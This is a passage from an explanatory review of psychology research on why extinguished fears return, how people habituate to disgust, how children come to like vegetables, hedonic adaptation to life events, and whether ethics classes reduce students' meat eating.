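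*A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 242 articles on the same effect in people, most of which tested participants about a day after extinction. The reviewers could not calculate an average size for the effect, partly because nearly every study had added its own manipulation, such as a drug. *Relapse of successfully treated anxiety and fear* (Boschen, Neumann and Waters, 2009) cites some clinical evidence from a small study of people treated for a fear of vomiting. Just under half of them had a significant return of anxiety.

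Boschen and colleagues also review tests of renewal. In one, people who feared spiders had a two-hour exposure session. A week later, those tested in a different place were moderately more afraid than those tested in the original place. A similar study found renewal after two weeks in people's heart rates and avoidance, but not in how afraid they said they were.

Renewal does not always appear. *The association between fear extinction, the ability to accomplish exposure* describes patients who took a follow-up test both where they were treated and somewhere new. The new setting made no difference to how close they came to the feared thing or how afraid they felt. Since treatment, their questionnaire scores had not worsened, but their fear at the closest point they reached had increased.

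To test for reinstatement, researchers taught students to fear a picture of a face by pairing it with shocks, then showed it without shocks. Students who later received shocks while listening to sounds rated the face as more frightening than the others did. Most evidence for reinstatement comes from fears that researchers created themselves, because it is harder to show with real phobias. When people who had been treated for snake or spider phobias received a shock on the forearm during an approach test, they became more nervous but no more afraid of the animal. The shock may have been too mild, since it did not raise their heart rates.

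### Two memories

As with food aversions, the usual explanation is that the new learning competes with the old instead of erasing it. The girl with the bee has learned that bees sting and that they don't, and the setting affects which comes to mind. Lang and colleagues develop this idea using a theory of ordinary memory in which every memory has two strengths. *Storage strength* is how well a person has learned something, and on this theory it never declines. *Retrieval strength* is how easily the memory comes to mind at a given moment, and memories compete for it. People who move house soon can't recall their old phone number, but they would recognize it at once and could relearn it quickly.

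On this account, exposure lowers the retrieval strength of the fear but not its storage strength. Lang and colleagues imagine a patient who, as a child, saw a rattlesnake bite someone on a hot summer day. Treatment takes place in autumn, in a clinic, with a large brown snake that seems friendly. How the patient reacts to the next snake depends partly on whether the encounter is more like the bite or the treatment. Older memories also tend to become easier to retrieve as time passes, which would explain spontaneous recovery. A single fright after treatment can undo much of its effect, because a fear with high storage strength regains its retrieval strength quickly.

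If the problem is retrieval, a reminder of the treatment should help, and there is evidence that it does. Boschen and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers treated people for fear of spiders, using a distinctive room, and later tested them in a different one. Those who recalled the treatment room before the test showed less return of fear than those who thought about something unrelated.

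The two-memory account explains why fear returns but not how much of it returns. Paskewitz and colleagues try to explain both with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which many researchers had dismissed because it seemed to predict that the fear would be completely erased. They point out that the rule predicts this only if we assume the learner ignores the surroundings, and the original 1972 paper did not make that assumption.

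Suppose the girl meets her harmless bees in a therapist's office, and treats both the bee and the office as clues about whether she will be stung. Her fear is now the sum of the two clues' strengths, and each surprise changes both. The first harmless bee lowers the bee's strength from 1 to 0.7 and the office's from 0 to −0.3.

| Harmless bees | Strength of the bee | Strength of the office | Fear in the office | Fear in a new place |
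|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The office has become a safety signal. Once it offsets her remaining fear, harmless bees no longer surprise her, so she stops learning while half of the original association is still intact. If she then meets a bee somewhere new, her fear returns to 0.5, an effect called renewal.

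The same sums can produce reinstatement. If a bee she never saw stings her once in the office, the office's strength rises from −0.5 to −0.2, so the sight of a bee there now causes a fear of 0.3. To produce spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues also assume that safety signals fade with time while danger signals do not. At the rate used in their simulations, the office's −0.5 shrinks to about −0.07 after 1,000 time steps, and fear in the office rises to 0.43. The assumption has some independent support from an earlier experiment, in which a learned safety signal had lost some of its power after 35 days, while a danger signal had lost none.

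Under the model, treatment should also last longer if it takes place in several settings. More bees in the same office would do almost nothing, but a new setting has no protective value yet, so a harmless bee is surprising again. A second setting would cut the remaining 0.5 to 0.25, and a third would cut it to about 0.13. The experimental evidence is broadly, but not entirely, consistent with this. Extinction in several settings often reduces renewal, whereas more than 160 trials in a single setting have failed to prevent it. But Boschen and colleagues also cite animal research in which as many as 800 trials did weaken renewal, which the basic rule does not predict.

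These numbers illustrate how fear could return and are not estimates for real patients. Paskewitz and colleagues chose the model's settings by hand and aimed only to reproduce which group of animals showed more fear. They also acknowledge results the model does not explain. For example, extinguishing three danger signals together protects against renewal less well than extinguishing two, but the model predicts the opposite.

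Berwian and colleagues favour a different model, in which people sort their experiences into kinds of situation. If bees suddenly stop stinging, the girl may conclude that bees in a therapist's office are a special case and not change her view of other bees. Her fear would then fall quickly but could return just as quickly. If she revised her view of bees in general, her fear would fall slowly and stay low. People may differ in which they do. In *Individual differences in learning predict the return of fear*, Hartley and Gershman (2017) found that spontaneous recovery of fear varied a great deal from person to person, and suggested that people learn in different ways. If so, rapid improvement in therapy is not necessarily a good sign.

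### Who relapses, and how often

People's automatic reactions at the end of treatment may help predict whose fear will return. In *Predicting Return of Fear Following Exposure Therapy With an Implicit Measure*, Vasey, Harbaugh and colleagues treated 40 people with a phobia of public speaking by having them give a series of short speeches in one session. They then took a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measured how readily they linked public speaking with dislike. The more negative this automatic reaction was, the more their fear had returned a month later. Improvements in reported fear or heart rate during treatment did not predict how much fear returned.

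Vasey and colleagues suggest that exposure can change how people feel about public speaking or teach them to manage a feeling that stays the same. Managing a feeling takes effort, so it may fail when someone is tired. This fits the results of instructed extinction, where people's expectations changed but their dislike mostly did not. However, the public-speaking study was small, and an earlier study with a similar measure found no such link.

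Researchers often say that fear returns in 19% to 62% of successfully treated patients. Fagioli, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), who reanalysed the public-speaking data, cite five works for this range in *Heart Rate Variability Predicts Therapy Outcome in Anxiety Disorders*, but these works do not give one agreed estimate. Boschen and colleagues, whose review is one of the five, put the figure at 33–50%. They also say that one-third to two-thirds of patients with anxiety disorders relapse after eight years, which is a different measure over a longer period.

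The range counts patients who experience what Fagioli and colleagues call "some degree" of return of fear, which means only that a fear that had declined has partly reappeared. A patient whose fear fell from 90 to 10 and then rose to 25 could count. Boschen and colleagues note that the fear does not usually return to its original strength, and Vasey and colleagues that the return is typically less than a full relapse. So the range does not mean that up to 62% of treatments fail. It also leaves out people whom the treatment never helped, because their fear never declined and so could not return.

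### Attempts to rewrite the memory

If fear returns because the old memory survives, a better treatment might change that memory. According to the theory of *reconsolidation*, recalling a memory makes it unstable for a while, and the brain then has to store it again. New information or a drug given during that period might alter the memory.

*Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* describes the best-known human experiment, by Schiller and colleagues in 2010. On the first day, participants learned to fear pictures that came with a shock to the wrist. On the second day, everyone went through extinction, but one group was reminded of the fear 10 minutes beforehand, another six hours beforehand, and a third not at all. On the third day, the experimenters measured how much participants sweated when they saw the pictures again. Fear had returned in every group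 except the one reminded 10 minutes before extinction. If the result held up, therapists could make the effects of exposure last just by adding a well-timed reminder.

At least two other teams reported similar results, but *Are fear memories erasable?* (2012) did not. It describes one experiment with pictures of things that people commonly fear and another with neutral pictures. In both, fear returned whether or not participants had been reminded of it before extinction.

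Experiments with propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, are similarly mixed. *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* cites several in which the drug, taken around the time of a reminder, eliminated a learned startle response, and three that failed to replicate this. One laboratory had reported that the drug worked only if the reminder contained exactly one surprise. When Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) from the same laboratory repeated the experiment in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, the drug had no detectable effect even with one surprise.

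Defenders of reconsolidation can reply that the reminders in the failed experiments did not make the memory unstable. This may be true, but nobody yet knows which reminders do, so the same reply could explain almost any failure. Berwian and colleagues still list reconsolidation as a way exposure might change an old memory, but they say researchers should test treatments based on such ideas before therapists adopt them.

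Ordinary extinction may partly change the old memory. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that extinguished responses usually return only partly, and that extinction seems to weaken some of the brain-cell connections that support the fear. This fits the revised Rescorla–Wagner rule better than it fits the idea that the stored fear never weakens.

### Renewal in ordinary likes and dislikes

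The same pattern appears, more weakly, when people form opinions of strangers. In *Generalization Versus Contextualization in Automatic Evaluation Revisited*, Gawronski, Hu and colleagues combined all the studies their research groups had run on this, published and unpublished. Participants typically read good things about a person against one background colour, then bad things about the same person against another, or the reverse. The researchers then briefly showed the person's picture, followed by a Chinese character, and asked whether the character was more or less pleasant than average. People tend to find the character more pleasant if they like the person they have just seen.

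When the second colour was in the background, people's reactions reflected what they had learned second. When the first colour was in the background, their reactions shifted back towards the first impression, by 0.25 standard deviations on average across 30 studies with 3,142 participants. Their reactions also shifted back when the colour was new to them, by 0.17 standard deviations across 27 studies with 2,930 participants. Gawronski and colleagues explain that people pay little attention to the setting when they form a first impression, so the impression applies everywhere. In their account, a contradiction surprises people and makes them notice where they are, which ties the new information to that setting.

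Both effects suggest that renewal is not limited to fear. But they are small, and the impressions were only minutes old, so the results do not show that someone who has given up a long-held dislike will feel it again on going home.

### Removed or only suppressed

A treatment has *removed* a response if the response stays away after a long delay, in new settings and after a fresh fright, and has *suppressed* it if the response stays away under only some of these conditions. Removal and suppression look the same on the last day of treatment, and a single follow-up visit to the same clinic cannot fully distinguish them. Even a patient who passes every test might still have a fear that some reminder would bring back, so there is better evidence that exposure suppresses phobias than that it ever removes one completely.

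For many patients, it hardly matters whether treatment has removed the phobia or only suppressed it. Someone who only meets spiders at home can practise in the kitchen, bathroom and cellar, and may never notice what is left of the fear. The difference matters more to anyone who wants to say what the patient now fears. If her phobia is only suppressed, she may be calm in the therapist's office and terrified in a friend's garden shed, and researchers who test her only in the office will report that she has recovered.

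## What do people get used to, and what do they not?

People also lose reactions they never had to learn. Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway line may wake at every train for the first week and sleep through them all a month later. This is habituation rather than extinction, because there was no learned link to weaken.

In the experiment with pea soup, showing the soup without the vomiting clips was extinction. Showing the clips until they no longer bothered anyone would have been habituation, because people find vomit disgusting without laboratory training. Older research can be confusing because, as *Habituation to pain* notes, some fields used to call habituation "adaptation", "fatigue" or even "extinction".

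### Habituation and sensitization

Even a sea slug habituates, withdrawing its gill less and less when something keeps touching it. *Learning in Plants* lists the usual features of habituation. The response falls steeply at first and then levels off. It falls faster when the stimulus is weak and when the repetitions come close together, and the effect spreads to similar stimuli. After a long break the response recovers, much as an extinguished fear does. A strong new stimulus can also bring it back, so the person by the railway might start noticing the trains again after a night with a fire alarm. According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, after each recovery the response declines faster or further when the repetition resumes.

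Repetition can also make a response stronger, which is called *sensitization*. A dripping tap may be more annoying after ten minutes than after one. In the 1970s Philip Groves and Richard Thompson proposed that habituation and sensitization happen at the same time, and that the response we see is their net result. *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* explains that on this theory, sensitization tends to dominate early in a series of repetitions and habituation later. A brief experiment might therefore find that people are getting more sensitive to something they would eventually get used to.

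### Five minutes of disgust

Disgust is a good test of how far habituation can go, because reasoning does little to reduce it. In *Forever yuck*, Dalmaijer, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested whether repetition works better. They showed 104 students a picture of faeces beside a picture of a household object, such as a scarf, and used an eye tracker to measure where the students looked. Each pair appeared 24 times for 12 seconds each, about five minutes in total.

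The students looked less at the faeces than at the object, and this avoidance was as strong at the end as near the beginning. They said they felt less disgusted, but only by about 7 points out of 100. When a second picture of faeces replaced the first, they avoided that one too.

A second experiment, with 99 students, compared disgust with fear. The students looked more at a picture of a snarling dog than at the object beside it the first time the dog appeared, but after that they looked at both about equally. They avoided looking at the picture of faeces throughout.

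Perhaps the students failed to get used to the picture because they kept looking away from it. To test this, Dalmaijer and colleagues paid another 93 students 25 cents for every few seconds they spent looking at the faeces, up to $10. The students looked at it for about 90% of the next five minutes. Once the money stopped, they avoided it as much as before.

The students' ratings don't match their eye movements, and it is unclear which to believe. The ratings may have fallen because the students guessed what the experimenters expected. In an earlier study, a placebo that was supposed to reduce disgust lowered people's ratings by 1.25 standard deviations but changed their looking by only 0.44. But looking away could also be a habit that survives after the feeling has weakened, and in either case five minutes had little effect.

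Repeated exposure can also strengthen a reaction, which is called sensitization. In *I've seen enough!*, Armstrong, Stewart and colleagues found that people avoided disgusting images more after seeing them repeatedly.

The stomach may be part of the reason disgust is so persistent. Disgusting pictures disturb the stomach's normal rhythm, and Nord, Dalmaijer and colleagues (2021), in *A Causal Role for Gastric Rhythm in Human Disgust Avoidance*, tested what happens when a drug steadies it. The 25 volunteers took domperidone, a common anti-nausea drug, on one visit and a placebo on another. On both visits, they were then paid to look at pictures of faeces. Afterwards, they avoided the pictures less if they had taken domperidone, but not if they had taken the placebo. They still reported as much disgust as before. The study was small and did not measure stomach rhythm directly, but it suggests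 that people get used to a disgusting sight more easily when their stomach does not react to it.

### Two years in a care home

People seem to get used to disgusting work. Paul Rozin found that after two or three months of dissecting a dead body, medical students felt less disgust at cold bodies, but not at ones that were still warm.

Rozin relied on what students said. Edgar, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term disgust habituation with limited generalisation in care home workers*, also measured what people looked at. They recruited 32 healthcare assistants from English care homes, who had done the job for about two years on average, and 50 people from the general population. Each person saw 16 pairs of pictures four times. Each pair had one neutral picture and one disgusting picture, which showed faeces, vomit, mucus, blood or wounds. The screen was blurred except for a small area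 around the mouse cursor, so the cursor's position showed what the person was looking at.

The comparison group avoided these pictures, and avoided them more with each repetition. The care workers showed no measurable avoidance, even of sights they were unlikely to meet in a care home, so whatever had changed was not limited to familiar sights such as soiled pads and bed sores.

On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 6, the workers reported less disgust than the comparison group at germs and dirt, but there was no reliable difference in sexual or moral disgust. The workers' lower disgust therefore did not clearly extend beyond the body.

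| Type of disgust | Care workers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Germs and dirt | 3.08 | 3.57 |
| Sexual | 2.37 | 2.61 |
| Moral | 2.98 | 3.43 |

Edgar and colleagues conclude that habituation spreads within bodily disgust but not beyond it. The questionnaire only weakly supports this, because the gap in moral disgust (0.45) is almost as large as the gap for germs and dirt (0.49). With so few people, the moral disgust gap just missed statistical significance and the germs and dirt gap just reached it. It would be surprising if cleaning up after people made anyone more tolerant of lying or theft, but this study cannot rule it out.

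A larger problem is that care workers choose their job. People who are easily disgusted may never apply, and those who do apply may soon leave. The longest-serving workers reported the least disgust at germs and dirt, which could mean that disgust fades with experience or that the most easily disgusted had already quit.

### Nappies and self-selection

Studying parents avoids this problem. Few people decide against having children because of nappies, and parents who find nappies revolting can't quit as they could quit a job. Huang, Dalmaijer‐Denning and colleagues (2026), in *Parents Develop Long‐Term Disgust Habituation*, therefore gave a similar picture test to 99 parents and 50 people without children. Twenty-eight of the parents had a youngest child who drank only milk. The other 71 had children who had started or finished moving to solid food, which makes a child's faeces look and smell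 much more like an adult's.

Parents of weaned or weaning children showed almost no avoidance of any of the pictures, including those of adult vomit and filthy toilets. Parents of milk-fed babies avoided all of them at least as much as people without children did. The researchers had instead expected parents to get used to whatever they were cleaning up, so that parents of milk-fed babies would stop avoiding the nappies of milk-fed babies but not those of weaned children.

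The nappies in the pictures came from strangers' children, so parents' known tendency to mind their own baby's nappies less than other people's cannot explain the result. The habituation also appeared to last. About two dozen parents had children who no longer wore nappies, and these parents avoided the pictures no more than those who were still changing nappies.

However, the study tested each person only once, so it did not observe any parent's disgust declining. The results would have been the same if the parents of older children had always been hard to disgust. The parents of milk-fed babies are some evidence against this, because if people who have children were less easily disgusted to begin with, these parents should have shown it too.

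But the same group's results are also hard to explain by habituation. Most of them changed at least six nappies a day, and some had older children and so had presumably been through weaning before. Huang and colleagues suggest that disgust may rise again while a baby is very young, to protect it from infection. But they also note that children's immune defences may be weaker between the ages of one and five, which counts against this idea. With only 28 people in the group, the result might be due to chance. A study that tested the same people before their first child, while the baby drank only milk, and after weaning could settle the matter.

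The parents' answers to questionnaires changed less than their behaviour. Parents of weaned children reported less disgust than other people at situations involving children, such as being vomited on. On a general disgust questionnaire, they scored about the same as people without children (2.08 and 2.12 out of 4), so someone who no longer looks away from vomit may still describe herself as squeamish.

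### Is it only a matter of time?

The simplest explanation for the difference between the students and the parents is the amount of exposure. The students looked at faeces for five minutes, while a parent who changes six nappies a day for two years changes more than 4,000. If sensitization is stronger at first and habituation is stronger later, short experiments will miss the habituation.

Besides having less time, the students only looked at a picture, while parents and care workers touch, smell and clean up the real thing for someone who needs them to. Dalmaijer and colleagues mention a study in which people with mild obsessive-compulsive symptoms touched contaminated objects and then themselves, and their disgust fell substantially in about 40 minutes. In another study that involved handling things such as used tissues, fear of contamination declined but disgust did not. Active contact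 may therefore speed up habituation, which would fit the finding that tasting pea soup helped more than looking at it. Nobody has yet compared minutes of exposure with months of it while keeping the kind of contact the same. The evidence does show that a short failed attempt is a poor guide to what years of practice would do.

### Learning to like vegetables

Much less exposure is enough to change what young children eat. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* (Holley, Farrow and Haycraft, 2017) includes seven studies that offered children aged two to five the same vegetable between 7 and 14 times. This worked in six of the studies, and in the seventh it worked with cauliflower but not with Brussels sprouts. *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children* (Nekitsing, Hetherington and Blundell-Birtill, 2018) reports that five tastings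 can be enough, though children need eight to ten on average. Parents often give up sooner because they take a child's grimace to mean real dislike.

An experiment in Danish kindergartens suggests that even fewer servings may be enough. Karagiannaki, Ritz and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, introduced 159 children to daikon, a large white radish. Three groups each received seven servings, either twice a week, once a week or once a fortnight. A comparison group tasted it only during the researchers' tests.

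| Group | Daikon eaten at the start | Right after the servings | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 30 g | 61 g | 110 g |
| Once a week | 9 g | 64 g | 82 g |
| Once a fortnight | 15 g | 75 g | 90 g |
| Tests only | 13 g | 35 g | 85 g |

Although children given extra servings of daikon began eating more of it sooner, six months later the comparison group's intake had risen about as much as the others'. The researchers conclude that a handful of small tastings is enough. But the children were also six months older and presumably hungrier, and every group had tasted daikon, so the study cannot separate the effect of a few tastings from that of growing up. More servings did not always help, since children who had daikon twice a week ate less at the seventh serving than at the sixth, perhaps because they were bored with it.

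Serving children a vegetable regularly can make them more willing to try it without making them like it more. *To Taste or Not to Taste* (Johnson and Johnson, 2025) reviews 15 studies relevant to Head Start, an American programme for young children from poor families. In one study, centres added certain vegetables to their menus twice a week for eight months. Children became more willing to try three of the nine target foods (turnip, rutabaga and beet), but they did not like any of them more than children elsewhere did. When the centres also used books, crafts and tasting lessons, the children came to like sweet potato, turnip and berries more. In a different study, liking rose just as much among children who had received no programme, so some of the increase may come with age.

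The Danish children did come to like daikon more, so tasting can change valence as well as behaviour. Nekitsing and colleagues explain the effect partly by familiarity and partly by learned safety, since the child eats the new food and nothing bad happens. This is close to the explanation for why tasting reduced disgust at pea soup. Unlike the parents' habituation to nappies, the effect is narrow. The Danish children did not reliably come to like broccoli, cauliflower, celeriac or beetroot any better, so parents may have to repeat the process for each vegetable.

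### Chili

Habituation can explain how a dislike fades into indifference, but not how people come to love something that once hurt them. Chili contains capsaicin, which activates the same nerve endings as painful heat. Small children usually reject chili, yet many millions of adults find food dull without it.

Around 1980, Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied chili eating in a Mexican village and among American students. They found that regular eaters were only slightly less sensitive to chili than other people. Regular eaters still felt much the same burn, but they had come to enjoy a sensation they had once disliked.

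Exposure alone does not seem to be enough. Rozin found that dogs and pigs in the village still preferred food without chili after years of eating it in household scraps. The children ate with parents and older siblings who enjoyed chili, which may explain the difference. Rozin also suggested that people enjoy the burn because they know it is harmless, much as they enjoy a roller coaster. If so, chili is an unusual case in which knowing that a food is safe helps change how it feels to eat it. Such knowledge did not help Seligman with his sauce. But the idea is hard to test, and nobody has shown that this knowledge would have that effect without the years of family meals.

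### Getting used to good and bad fortune

If people can get used to nappies and chili, they might get used to almost anything. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people adapt to improvements in their lives, so they must keep improving them just to stay as happy as they were. This idea became known as the "hedonic treadmill". Later versions hold that each person has a *set point*, a usual level of happiness that they return to after both good and bad events.

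The best-known evidence comes from a 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people recently paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22 others. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference that could easily be chance. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday things such as talking with a friend. The accident victims rated their happiness at 2.96, which is higher than most of us would expect but clearly lower than the winners' rating, even though people often retell the study as showing that the two groups were equally happy. Like the study of parents, this study compared different people at a single time.

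Panel studies avoid this weakness by questioning the same people every year, so researchers can see how satisfied someone was before an event. In 2004 Richard Lucas, Andrew Clark, Yannis Georgellis and Ed Diener used 15 years of answers from more than 24,000 people in Germany to study unemployment. People's satisfaction with life fell sharply when they lost their jobs and then partly recovered. On average, it did not return to its old level even after they found work again. People who had been unemployed before took a new spell just as hard as those who had not, although habituation should have made it easier for them.

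Disability also seems to cause a lasting drop in satisfaction. In 2007 Lucas followed 679 people in a German panel and 272 in a British one from before they became disabled until several years afterwards. Their satisfaction dropped by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations, with larger drops for more severe disabilities, and recovered little. A year later Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, who also used British data, found more adaptation. They estimated that people regained about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. Neither analysis found that people adapted completely.

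It is less clear why people adapt to some misfortunes and not others. One possibility is that people get used to things that repeat with little change, such as dirty nappies, while unemployment keeps bringing new events, such as rejection letters and unpaid bills. Chronic pain or a steep staircase may likewise keep causing new problems for someone with a disability.

People get used to good things as well. In the German panel, people became more satisfied around the time they married, but within a few years the average person was back to roughly their earlier level. The general rules of habituation also apply to rewards. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* uses them to predict that an animal working for food will slow down as a session goes on, work faster again after a long break, and lose interest sooner if the food comes every 10 seconds than if it comes every 100.

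Habituation dulls people's responses to pleasant and unpleasant things alike, so it is poor evidence that someone has learned what a thing is worth. A nurse who no longer minds bedpans may be better off for it. A husband who no longer notices his wife's kindness has gone through a similar process, but it would be strange to say he has found out that her kindness does not matter. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances. Whichever side is right, the fact that someone no longer minds low pay or a damp flat does not show that these things have stopped being bad for them.

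## Can argument change moral attitudes?

Habituation can change how people feel about something without giving them a reason to feel differently, whereas argument is meant to work through reasons. People usually think they have reasons for their moral attitudes, so argument seems more likely to change these attitudes than their other preferences.

People who change their minds after hearing an argument are easy to find, but it is harder to show that the argument caused the change. Students in a philosophy class may also be influenced by a wish to please the teacher, by classmates who are having second thoughts, or, in some classes, by an upsetting film. And a student who now says that eating meat is wrong may still eat it the next day.

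### A class on eating meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) studied 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Schwitzgebel doubted that ethics classes affect how students behave, while Cokelet and Singer expected that they would.

About half the students read a ten-page article by James Rachels, which argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could also watch an 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. The other students did the same with an article and a video about giving to charity.

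The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. They focused mainly on purchases of at least $4.99, because smaller ones were often snacks and drinks. Before the class, 52% of these larger purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. About a week after the class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

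Of the 133 students with enough receipts to judge, only one seemed to have become vegetarian, so the drop came from many students buying a little less meat. The drop lasted at least several weeks, with no sign of fading. But a second measure of behaviour showed no effect. The students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and 10% of those who used it chose a vegetarian meal, whichever class they had taken. Only a third of the students used the voucher, so this result does not rule out a difference of up to 6 percentage points.

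In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the experiment with 730 new students. This time everyone studied the ethics of eating meat, but only half of the discussion groups watched the film. They had receipts for 113 of these students, which they compared with receipts from 226 students who were not taking the courses.

| Share of larger purchases containing meat | Before | After |
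|---|---|---|
| 2020: class on meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2020: class on charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2023: class on meat, with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2023: class on meat, no film | 50% | 47% |
| 2023: no class | 52% | 53% |

Across both versions of the 2023 class, the share fell from 51% to 42%. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% at the start of term to 54% a few days after the class. No control group answered these questions, so some of the rise might have happened without the class, but the 2020 experiment had one and found a similar gap.

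Neither experiment followed students' opinions for more than about a week after the class. The researchers had hoped to track purchases for a year or more, but the pandemic closed the campus restaurants. The evidence that the change lasted therefore comes only from students' purchases over several weeks.

### Did the reasons do the work?

Schwitzgebel and his colleagues suggest three ways the class could have worked. The argument may have convinced students, the suffering of the animals may have upset them, or the people around them may have made eating less meat seem normal.

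Comparing students who saw the film with those who did not tests the second possibility. The film made no detectable difference to opinions. Afterwards, 51% of the students who had seen it agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 56% of the others. A reading and a fairly unemotional discussion were enough to change what students said. The film may have helped to change what they bought, since meat purchases fell much further among those who saw it. In a rough calculation from the published figures, this gap is barely statistically significant for larger purchases and not significant for purchases of all sizes taken together. The calculation treats every purchase as independent, although many came from the same students.

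Some evidence also points to social influence. At the end of each class, the teaching assistant invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, then left the room. Overall, 39% pledged, but the figure ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. Students whose assistants said they were vegetarian also agreed more with the argument than students whose assistants said they ate meat. But the latter students' opinions shifted too, so a wish to please a vegetarian teacher cannot be the whole explanation.

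Students in the charity class read and discussed Singer's article, which argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. They were no more likely than students in the meat class to condemn luxury spending, and were less inclined to give it up. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the article may have annoyed them or made them realize how much they would have to give up. The two classes had the same format, so an hour with a philosopher does not by itself explain the change in opinions about meat. The topic may explain it, since the researchers chose meat partly because they thought students' opinions about it were unstable.

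The link between students' opinions and purchases is weaker than one would expect if the argument had changed what they bought by changing their opinions. In the 2020 experiment, the correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying meat was only −0.13. In the replication, 35% of the larger purchases by students who condemned factory-farmed meat contained meat, compared with 50% for other students. Some students may have already believed that eating meat was wrong, and the class prompted them to act on that belief. Others may have found ham less appealing after reading about pigs, which would be a change in valence rather than in moral judgement.

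In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues gave some people a philosophical argument for helping distant strangers and others an emotional appeal with a picture of a child in need. Both increased donations, and neither was significantly more effective. So an argument can affect behaviour without an emotional appeal, but a single donation does not show that the donor's moral views have changed permanently.

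### Why are ethics professors no better than their colleagues?

A career spent on moral argument does not appear to make people behave better, even if an hour of it changes what students buy for lunch. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors in a series of studies. As Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarize the results, ethicists did not behave better in giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails or keeping in touch with their mothers. They were also no less likely to litter, steal library books or, in 1930s Germany, join the Nazi party.

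Eating meat is the most relevant example, because philosophers do hold distinctive views about it. In a survey that Schwitzgebel and Rust published in 2014, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the philosophers reported eating meat about as often as the others. Argument seems to have changed their opinions but not their eating habits.

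*The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schönegger and Wagner, 2019), a later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries, partly contradicts this result. Ethicists again behaved no better than other academics on most issues, but they were more critical of eating meat and reported eating less of it.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against the influence of argument than they seem. People are not randomly assigned to become ethicists, so we do not know how the same people would have behaved as chemists. Few people would defend most of the behaviours on the list, such as littering, so ethicists who do these things already have arguments against them.

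At least two explanations could reconcile the findings about ethics professors with those about students. Schwitzgebel suggests that people mostly try to behave about as well as those around them. A class may change students' impression of what their peers do, while an ethicist's colleagues eat as they did before. If so, argument changes behaviour mainly by changing what seems normal. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggests instead that ethics professors already changed when they were students and have since settled into their habits, which would mean that argument changes behaviour directly but only once.

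### Three years of lunches

In the longest follow-up of this kind, Andrew Jalil and two colleagues gave some economics classes at Occidental College a 50-minute talk on how meat affects the climate and health, and compared them with classes that did not hear it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that in the first year, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the meals bought by students who heard the talk, then slowly returned to roughly its old level. But *Eating to Save the Planet*, a Vegan Society briefing on the same study, reports that the effect was stronger in the first semester and still statistically significant over the full academic year.

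The follow-up supports the second account. *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) analysed more than 103,000 meals bought by 213 students. Compared with the control group, students who had heard the talk reduced the share of their meals containing meat by 4.6 percentage points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. Part of this increase arose because some of the students who had responded least graduated and left the study. Among the 145 who stayed for all three years, the reductions were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points.

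The two accounts may differ because the description of fading is based only on the students who heard the talk, while the follow-up compares them with the control group and adjusts for the date, the time of day and each student's earlier habits. This may not fully explain the disagreement, since Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe the control group as steady. The follow-up is still the better guide because it covers more time and uses a proper comparison. Its main weakness is that the researchers assigned whole classes to hear the talk or not, and the original study had only ten classes.

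The talk, however, consisted mainly of information and practical advice rather than moral argument. It told students that Americans eat three times as much meat as experts consider healthy, corrected the idea that people need meat, gave them a list of plant-based meals on campus and urged them to eat less meat for the sake of the climate. A student could have eaten less meat out of concern for the planet or for his own health, and the meal records cannot show which. They do show that an hour of information can change behaviour for years, whereas information did not change Seligman's dislike of béarnaise. Most of the students presumably still liked meat, but they had learned about its consequences, and information can change beliefs of that kind.

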